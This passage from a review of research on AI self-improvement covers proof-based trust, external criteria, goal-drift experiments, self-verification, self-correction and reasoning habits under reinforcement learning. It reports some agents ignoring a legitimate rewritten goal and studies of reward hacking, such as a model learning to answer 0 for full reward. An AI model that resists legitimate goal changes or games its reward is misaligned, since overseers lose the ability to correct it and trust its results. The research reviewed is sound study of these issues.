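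One partial answer uses a series of formal systems, each strong enough to prove the one below it reliable. A parent at level 10 can trust a successor at level 9, which can trust one at level 8. This allows ten rewrites, but each successor can prove less than its parent, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement. Another answer is to give up certainty and reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason this way, though he did not show that such agents do preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

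Even a small risk of corrupting the goal accumulates over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is about 37 per cent. A system that rewrites itself often would need to be extremely confident that each rewrite preserves the goal, or have some way to detect and undo mistakes.

The simplest response is to leave part of the system fixed. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, while the AI it produces can still become very powerful. This would make the system's behaviour easier to reason about, but the system could not improve the fixed part, and McCarthy's third feature requires that it be able to improve all but its most routine behaviour.

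### When the criterion is outside the system

Evolution is a serious counterexample to the idea that improvement needs an explicit goal. It produced human intelligence from organisms that did not know they were improving, and natural selection has no goal either. It was enough that organisms that left more descendants became more common. Automated program search works similarly. The programs that AlphaEvolve edits do not contain the goal of getting a higher score. That goal comes from the user's scoring function.

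An external criterion also avoids the Löbian obstacle. A test can compare a new version with the old one, so nobody has to prove that the new one will do better. Schmidhuber had already taken this approach in his success-story algorithm, which lets a learner modify the way it learns but periodically undoes changes that have not led to faster reward. Suppose a learner earns 100 points in its first 100 hours. It makes change A and earns 200 points in the next 100 hours, then makes change B and earns 150 in the 100 hours after that. It has averaged 1.75 points an hour since A but only 1.5 since B, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A, because 1.75 is higher than the lifetime average of 1.5.

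The learner does not have to understand why B was worse. Schmidhuber considers the method much less powerful than proof, because the learner measures changes only after making them. Some changes also take a long time to show a benefit, or do harm that no later check can undo.

Omohundro points to a related weakness in evolution, which corrects only the failures that occur. He describes a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Birds had not evolved among shiny bumpers, so evolution had not corrected this behavior. Omohundro thinks a system that understands its goal can look for such failures in advance. An explicit goal may therefore make self-improvement faster and safer, even if self-improvement doesn't require one.

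The external criterion still has to be fairly stable. A search that favoured short programs in one round and long ones in the next would undo its own work. The criterion also has to measure the right thing. Samuel and Lenat both guarded against reward hacking by making part of their programs impossible for the system to change.

Stability should mean that the system being improved cannot weaken the criterion to make itself look better. People should still be able to change the criterion, since they may need to correct it, as AlphaEvolve's users do. A stable, well-chosen criterion is therefore plausibly a precondition for self-improvement, but a person or another program can supply it. A system that chooses its own tasks has to supply more of the criterion itself.

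### Do language-model agents keep an assigned goal?

Developers usually give a language-model agent its goal in a system prompt, which the model reads before anything else. Although the goal is explicit, the agent may gradually stop following it during a long task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift and measure it in a simulated investment fund.

The agent managed a portfolio, and its system prompt told it either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each step represented three months of trading. One group of stocks suited profit and another suited low emissions, so the agent had to choose between the goals. In the pressure test, it received news stories and emails favouring the other goal over 30 steps, but no direct order to change. Arike and colleagues measured the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its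 assigned goal, and compared it with the share in a run without pressure. If that share was 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They ran each test with 20 random variations.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a sentence that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced drift. More capable models did not always drift less. With profit as the goal and the simpler prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while two weaker models scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

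The agents in these runs may have remembered their goal and still moved away from it. Arike and colleagues found that messages were most effective at drawing agents off their goal when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. An agent that switched from pursuing profit to lowering emissions may have been acting on its training, in which case the test measured a conflict between two goals.

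In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a subgoal serving its main goal of cutting emissions, and switch back once the fund reached a certain size. Arike and colleagues wanted to detect early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system starts to treat a subgoal as its permanent goal. They measured two failures in the ten steps after the agent should have switched back: buying the wrong stocks and not selling the wrong ones it already held. Drift increased with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

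To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead filled the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most correlations were not statistically significant.

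*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models. It calculated drift from the money currently in each group of stocks, so an agent could recover from an earlier mistake. An agent with a quarter of its budget in the wrong stocks and the rest in the right ones scored 0.25. With a stronger prompt, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed close to zero through 30 steps of pressure.

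Models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had abandoned its goal, then let the model continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently. In a harder version with a 32-step subgoal, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the old stocks.

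This matters for self-improvement because a new version often starts from the records, notes or code of an older one. An agent that keeps its goal when starting afresh may lose it after inheriting another agent's mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because no agent in either study changed its own weights or scaffold. Both studies also used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and the effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the models recovered after inheriting another agent's record. Menon and colleagues suspect this was because sorting a queue was easier than managing a portfolio.

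The emergency-room test also shows why a low drift score is not always desirable. The pressure on the agent came from patients dying and from messages urging it to treat the sickest first. An agent that resisted kept its assigned goal, but many people would want it to question that goal. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

In one of their experiments, models pursued profit for 15 steps and then received a rewritten system prompt that made low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length usually switched. Qwen3-235B therefore failed both tests, following another agent's drift in one and ignoring a legitimate change of goal in the other. Both times, it continued the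 behaviour already in its record.

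## The case for reliable feedback

A self-improving system can take its goal from outside, as AlphaEvolve takes a scoring function from its user. But the score must keep separating good changes from bad ones as the system improves. Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked what a system would need if nobody outside could help it after it started.

### Schaul's closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) imagines an agent that learns inside a closed system, which takes in nothing from outside. An observer outside the system measures how well the agent performs but cannot send the results back in, so the agent has to learn from a proxy inside the system, such as a reward function or a program that criticises its work. Schaul calls the process self-improvement if the agent's outputs affect what it later learns from and its performance keeps rising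 by the observer's measure.

He calls it recursive if the outputs can also serve as the agent's later inputs, as when a language model reads text it wrote. This is a weaker sense of "recursive" than the usual one, because it doesn't require each gain to make the next one easier. He calls a recursive process that takes place in language "Socratic learning".

Schaul derives three conditions from this set-up. The first is that feedback must be informative and aligned. The agent learns little from a signal that is too rare, too late or mostly noise. Aligned feedback ranks outputs roughly as the observer would, and it has to keep doing so after the agent has become much more able. Reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct behaviour but has no way to correct errors in the feedback.

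The agent also needs a broad range of experience. Its own actions largely determine its data, so if it stops trying something, it stops getting feedback on that. A critic that always ranks the better of two answers higher doesn't help if the agent never produces the better one. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine made little progress without its archive, even with the same tests.

The remaining condition is scale, meaning enough memory and computing power. Schaul mostly sets it aside. He points out that fairly simple reinforcement learning has solved very hard problems when it had enough computing power, and he thinks any shortage may be temporary.

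He claims that an agent in a closed system can master any desired ability if it meets all three conditions. This is close to true by definition, because the conditions ask for *sufficient* feedback, coverage and resources. If an agent failed, someone could always say one of them had been insufficient. The conditions are more useful for working out why a system stalled than for predicting whether a new one will succeed.

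### The proof-checking example

In Schaul's main example, the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system also contains a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty store of lemmas, which are smaller results that help prove larger ones. The agent earns one point each time the checker accepts a new proof of a statement in the collection.

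Many of these statements will be too hard to prove directly, but the agent may learn to break them into lemmas, prove those, and add them to the store. As the store grows, the agent can prove more of the collection, and may eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis. This would be recursive self-improvement in the stronger sense, since each useful lemma makes later proofs easier.

Schaul says the example avoids most of the difficulty of feedback. The checker applies the same exact rules however able the agent becomes, so a persuasive but faulty proof gets no reward. In language more generally, exact scores tend to exist only for narrow tasks, while broader scores, such as a language model's rating of an answer, are easier to exploit. He thinks no current way of training language models has good enough feedback for Socratic learning. Predicting the next word of real text is only loosely related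 to being useful, and gives no guidance beyond what the text contains. People's preferences are aligned by definition, but a closed system cannot collect them. A model trained to imitate those preferences could be part of the system, but the agent might learn to get high scores from it without doing good work.

Even in mathematics, the checker tests only whether a proof is valid, and someone still has to decide which results are worth proving. If the agent earned a point for any new lemma, it could collect points forever by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on. Schaul's reward prevents this by giving points only for proving statements in the collection. But if nothing in the collection led towards the Riemann hypothesis, the agent could prove every statement there without getting any closer to proving the hypothesis.

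For other subjects, Schaul proposes "language games", such as debates or negotiations, in which agents exchange text under fixed rules and each receives a score at the end. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything an agent might do, and playing many games would broaden the agent's experience. A further critic would decide which games were worth playing, perhaps based on what the agent had learned from them. This critic could be less precise than one that judged every answer, but it would still have to be aligned with the observer. Schaul accepts that people building a very powerful system should keep checking it and intervene when necessary, though the system would then no longer be closed.

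### When checking is easier than answering

Where no exact checker exists, a language model might check its own answers. This helps only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues measured this difference in *Mind the Gap* (2024) and called it the generation-verification gap. A model answers each problem many times, judges its own answers and keeps the ones it rates highly. The gap is the average quality of the answers it keeps minus the average quality of all its answers. Training the model on the answers it kept can then make the improvement last.

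Suppose a model answers a problem 100 times and gets it right 40 times. Its verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so it accepts 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Of the 48 accepted answers, 75 per cent are right, and the gap is 35 percentage points. In general, if a share *p* of answers are right and the verifier accepts a share *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

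*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If a model gives 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, a verifier that accepts half of each will keep 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the share of right answers stays at 40 per cent. Rejecting more answers raises that share only if the verifier rejects a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

The same verifier adds fewer percentage points of accuracy to a better model. If 90 of the 100 answers had been right, filtering would have raised accuracy to about 98 per cent, a gap of 8 points. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. The relative gap is 58 per cent in the first example and 76 per cent in the second.

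The study tested several families of pretrained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The smallest models solved some school mathematics problems, but nearly all the methods of checking failed to improve their results. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

The gap also depended on the task. Song and colleagues gave the Qwen-2 models four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and a set of trivia questions.

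| Size of model | Sudoku: answers right | Sudoku: gap | Trivia: answers right | Trivia: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.6% | 0.0 points | 13.9% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion weights | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| 72 billion weights | 8.8% | 17.0 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points |

Models of every size gained almost nothing on trivia. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know a fact can neither state it nor recognise it. On Sudoku, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, but the smaller ones gained nothing, even though a completed grid is easy to check. They had probably seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked Sudoku. A particular model may therefore be unable to check answers that are easy to check in principle.

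In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify the result for trivia. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them as they learned. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could state it, and this gap usually shrank with more training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the old ones faster than the ability to recognise them. A gap can therefore exist for half-learned facts, but it may be of little use for self-improvement, because a model that recognises the right answer but almost never produces it gives the filter little to keep.

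Repeating the process did not help for long. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own accepted answers and tested them. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models did not last longer. The worked example suggests one reason. The 12 wrong answers left after the first round were the ones the verifier had mistaken for right. If it makes the same mistakes in the second round, it accepts everything and the gap is zero, even though a quarter of the answers are wrong. Song and colleagues also found that the models' answers became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many. This loss of coverage may have occurred because poor feedback led the model to throw away right answers that were rare.

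A different verifier might not share the model's mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Stronger models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model.

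Lu and colleagues found that better models did not gain more from checking themselves, which seems to conflict with the growth Song and colleagues reported. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers but in 1 or 2 per cent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The two studies also used different measures. Lu and colleagues measured the absolute gain, which tends to shrink as first answers improve, while Song and colleagues found their trend in the relative gap.

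### Can a model correct itself?

Besides choosing among answers, a model can use its judgment to review and revise a single answer, but early language models did this badly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside feedback. Every model they tested on mathematics and common-sense questions became less accurate.

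| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-2, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent on the common-sense questions. But the questions were multiple-choice, so even random guessing would score better if it stopped at the correct answer. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

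Later studies found more varied results. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models failed to correct mistakes because they lacked the knowledge or because they didn't use it. The test placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that corrected 80 per cent of mistakes in the user's message but 28 per cent in its own answer would have a "blind spot" of 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The average for 14 models was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models often had the necessary knowledge. Tsui attributes the problem to fine-tuning data that contained very few examples of someone noticing a mistake and correcting it.

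Tsui had planted most of these mistakes. When he took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The blind spot is real, but it may explain only a small part of why models don't correct their own errors.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows why revision can help one model and hurt another. The change in accuracy is

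(1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*,

where *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1 per cent of its right ones. It started at only 17.4 per cent, so revision raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. A model with the same rates that started at 80 per cent would lose about 8 points, and the break-even point is about 65 per cent. A more accurate model has more right answers to spoil, so it has to be much more careful about changing them. Across 29 models and three kinds of task, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations.

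Models do better when they can check an answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Reviewing their answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100 per cent. No model changed more than 2.1 per cent of its answers from right to wrong. On very hard multiple-choice questions written for experts, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6 per cent of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point.

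These results show that self-correction without outside feedback is possible, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation. Stav and colleagues compared a revised answer with a single first answer, not with a vote among several independent answers. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote among nine answers scored 88.2 per cent on school mathematics, while a debate using the same number of answers scored 83.0 per cent.

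A majority vote can also serve as feedback for training. The method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, so no one has to supply the right one. But this can reward wrong answers if the model gives them consistently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems. Its reasoning had reached the right answers, but it earned full reward for giving 0 because all its attempts agreed. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have still not settled when training without correct answers works.

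### Open-endedness and a source of evidence

In an earlier paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), including Schaul, emphasize discovery instead. They argue that a system that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks must keep making discoveries. They define an open-ended system as one whose products are novel and learnable for an observer. The products are novel if, however many the observer has seen, some later ones will be harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of them makes later ones easier to predict.

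A television showing random static soon stops being novel, because once the observer has learned that the static is random, there is nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to an arbitrary new channel, it stays surprising but is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, was both novel and learnable, because it kept finding strategies that human experts did not expect but could learn from.

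Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because an observer who had fully learned the patterns in that text would eventually find nothing new in the model's outputs. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker when developers retrain the model on new data or put new material in its prompt. To make a system open-ended, they suggest having it propose ideas, test them against "a source of evidence", and add what it learns to its knowledge, as scientists do.

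Schaul's closed system can get reliable evidence in mathematics and Go, because a proof checker or a set of rules can supply it from inside. In most science, the evidence has to come from outside. A group of agents could not find out whether a new drug works just by debating it, for example. A closed system might still draw many new conclusions from what it already knows, but it would need outside input to learn new facts about the world.

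Open-endedness is less convincing as a precondition for self-improvement in general. A program could keep designing strange new aircraft that engineers could learn from, even if none flew better than the last. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features matter, and one observer might care only about performance. But to guide itself, the system needs what they call a proxy observer inside it, which must match the real observer's interests, as Schaul's proxy must. Improvement can also be unsurprising, as with AlphaEvolve's small saving in Gemini's training time. Open-endedness is more plausibly a condition for improvement that never levels off.

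### Abilities or surroundings?

The Sudoku results show why it is difficult to call feedback an ability of the system. The smaller models could not improve by judging their own grids. But they could learn from any correct grids they produced if a short program checked the rows, columns and boxes and accepted only correct grids. Whether these models have what self-improvement requires may therefore depend on whether someone gives them such a program.

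Coverage depends on the agent exploring and on its surroundings containing something worth finding. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. It gained new abilities for about a month, then its progress began to level off because both the range of tasks and the size of its neural network were limited. Schaul's conditions therefore apply to the agent and its surroundings together, and a strong checker or a rich set of tasks can make up for some of what the agent lacks.

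Training can also use outside feedback to teach a system to assess its own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model to write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check directly. The model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws in them. The researchers had mathematicians score a sample of proofs and trained the verifier to match their scores. Because the verifier could give the right score while inventing flaws, they trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real. They then rewarded the proof-writing model both for good proofs and for accurate assessments of its own work.

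As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier had to improve too. Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof, had the second checker confirm any flaws it reported, and trained the verifier on the results. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with those of experts. The final model both wrote and checked its proofs, and mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The verifier had first learned to check proofs from human judgment, and two rounds are too few to show how long it could keep up with improving proofs without more human input.

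## Must useful reasoning habits be present before training?

DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from mathematicians' scores how to check proofs. A model might also start checking its work unprompted, if checking leads to more correct answers and training rewards those. But an agent gets no feedback on what it never tries, as Schaul's condition of broad experience implies, so training cannot strengthen checking in a model that never does it. Some researchers therefore think that reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviours more frequent, while others think that it can create new ones. If the first group is right, reinforcement learning cannot give a system a useful habit that pretraining left out, and someone has to supply that habit from outside.

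### Four habits in a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two small language models the same reinforcement learning, and one ended up twice as accurate as the other. The models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, were both base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

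The task was Countdown, a puzzle from a television game show. The player gets a few numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge, so success depends mostly on how well a model searches. Gandhi and colleagues chose the numbers at random, so neither model is likely to have memorised the answers.

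They looked for four habits that skilled human problem solvers also use.

| Habit | What the model does | Example with 25, 30, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Compares a result with what the problem asks for | 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 is 43, which is too high |
| Backtracking | Drops an approach that is failing and tries another | Stops adding 30 and 25, and subtracts instead |
| Subgoal setting | Chooses an intermediate step to complete first | Makes a small number from the two large ones: 30 − 25 = 5 |
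| Backward chaining | Works from the target to what it would require | 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8 |

The last two can overlap, since the 8 found by working backwards can then serve as a subgoal. These subgoals are more modest than those of an agent pursuing a goal over many tasks, because the model drops them once it has answered.

Training lasted 250 steps. A correct answer earned one point, and an answer in the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60 per cent. Llama reached about 30 per cent.

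Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the habits in the answers. As Qwen improved, it used verification and backtracking more, while Llama used little of either throughout. Qwen had also used all four habits more often than Llama before training. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, used them more than the small Llama did but still seldom backtracked, so size alone did not produce them.

### Giving Llama the habits

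Qwen and Llama learned from different text and differ in many other ways, so comparing them could not show that the habits caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore added the habits to Llama and repeated the training. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown problems in five styles. One style used all four habits, another used only backtracking, and the other three each combined backtracking with one other habit. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

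The examples had also taught Llama to write longer answers, which let a model do more computation. To test whether length alone was enough, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples with no reasoning and, separately, on examples with meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning. In both cases Llama finished at about 30 to 35 per cent, close to its original result.

Llama did just as well when every example showed the right habits but reached a wrong answer, so it had not simply learned from Claude's correct answers. This makes sense because the examples only had to show Llama a way to search, and the reinforcement learning that followed would reward correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a weaker model's reasoning can help start the training of a stronger one. The experiment does not quite show this, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more capable than Llama even when it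 got Countdown problems wrong.

All these examples came from Countdown, so the researchers also tried more general text. They sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that backtracking and verification were rare. They made two sets of training text of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed these habits and one from documents that mostly lacked them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, reasoning and answers. Llama caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after further pretraining on the second.

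This is the most persuasive part of the study, because the two sets had the same format and the same amount of mathematics. Its one weakness is that the larger Qwen model was instructed to include the habits when it rewrote text for the habit-rich set, so Llama may have learned them partly from that model's reasoning and not only from human writing.

### Were the habits necessary?

Gandhi and colleagues describe the habits as necessary for this kind of self-improvement. Their experiments give strong evidence that the habits help, but weaker evidence that they are necessary. Llama improved from a low starting score to about 30 per cent while showing little of any of the habits, so they were not needed for improvement to begin. The claim can therefore only be that improvement soon stops without them.

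Testing that claim would require removing the habits from a model that already had them. Gandhi and colleagues came closest when they fine-tuned Qwen on examples with empty reasoning, after which it stopped trying out the habits and did worse. But those examples taught Qwen to leave out written reasoning altogether, so they removed much more than the four habits.

The study also doesn't show that Llama could never have found the habits by itself. Each training step used 256 problems with four attempts at each, so the whole run of about 250 steps produced about 256,000 attempts. A habit that appeared in one attempt in 1,000 would have turned up about 256 times, but one that appeared in one attempt in a million would probably not have turned up at all. A model that "lacks" a habit may therefore only use it too rarely for a particular training run to reinforce it.

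The four habits were not equally useful. After Llama had learned all of them, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of the weakened habits persisted when Llama had learned it alongside backtracking only. Neither was necessary in this game, perhaps because Countdown involves so little search. If a solution uses every number once, there are at most 192 ways to combine three numbers and 7,680 ways to combine four, and many of these are equivalent. A model can often succeed by trying combinations and checking them. This would work less well in a long proof, where planning probably matters more. Checking is also unusually easy in Countdown, because a model only has to do the arithmetic. In other tasks, checking an answer may be little or no easier than producing one. Gandhi and colleagues expect other habits to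 matter in programming or creative writing, but tested only this game.

The counts also depend on what a model puts into words. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still rejecting wrong combinations, but a count of explicit checks would tend to miss this.

Llama got its habits from Claude's examples or from text that another model had rewritten. The study shows that a system can acquire the habits after pretraining if someone supplies them, but it doesn't show whether a system could acquire them without that help.

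### Later tests of the habits

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, used the same two models and the same game to study reasoning that resembles a conversation, in which a model asks itself questions, changes its point of view and settles disagreements. A base model began to reason this way more often when training rewarded only accuracy and correct formatting, without any examples of conversation. Models that were first fine-tuned on conversational examples improved faster than models first fine-tuned on monologues, especially early in training. This suggests that conversational reasoning is useful, but not that it must be present before training.

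Kim and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour while it was writing. In a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal pattern of activity that went with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown problems from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and made all four of Gandhi's habits more frequent. Suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. However, in a statistical model of the results, the habits had an effect of 0.066 and other routes had an effect of 0.228, which suggests that the habits account for less than a quarter of the gain.

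In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), reinforcement learning on several kinds of task made all four habits more frequent, raising their combined share of reasoning steps from about 11 to 17 per cent. Subgoal setting rose from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent and backward chaining from 0.0 to 1.0 per cent. Training on Countdown weakened these two habits, and the contrast supports the view that their value depends on the task. The paper does not claim that the habits caused the model to improve.

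Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, are more sceptical. They examined mathematical and scientific problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning, and found that verification, backtracking and similar habits contributed little to its success. One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, stopped improving after about 120 steps, even with eight times as many training problems. It still failed all four attempts at about 29 per cent of its training questions. When the researchers told it that its answers to these questions were wrong, it corrected about 7 per cent. With a written critique of each step, it corrected 55 per cent. A model that reliably rechecks its work may still gain little if it cannot find the mistake.

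Reasoning habits such as reflection might be more valuable in training than in use. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports evidence that reflection mostly confirms an answer the model has already reached, but that examples of reflection in the training data make the model's first attempts more accurate.

### Does training exceed the base model?

The dispute extends beyond four habits. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reinforcement learning enables models to solve any problems that their base models could not. It used pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem in only 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning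 creates new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts each gets.

In most comparisons, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with more attempts. One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on 821 math problems that it had not trained on.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
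|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training makes it always solve the first and never the second. Its average accuracy rises from 5 to 50 per cent. Before training, it would almost certainly have solved both problems within 256 attempts, but now it solves only the first.

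On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 within its allotted attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the difference. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution to most of those problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, although the trained model did solve one programming problem that the base model missed.

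By contrast, a model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can add new patterns of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning only helps a model find its existing ones more efficiently. This fits Gandhi's experiment, in which Llama did much better once it had outside examples to learn from.

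Not all of Yue and colleagues' results fit this conclusion. They compared six methods of reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. With 256 attempts per problem, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model, at 96.4 to 97.4 per cent against 96.2 per cent. They also left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model past its base.

It is hard to decide what a base model can already do, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability and would eventually produce almost any solution if given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 23 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024, so the same ability can look absent in one test and present in another. For self-improvement, making a rare ability reliable may matter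 more than gaining the rare ability in the first place, since a system can hardly build on a skill that works once in 1,000 attempts.

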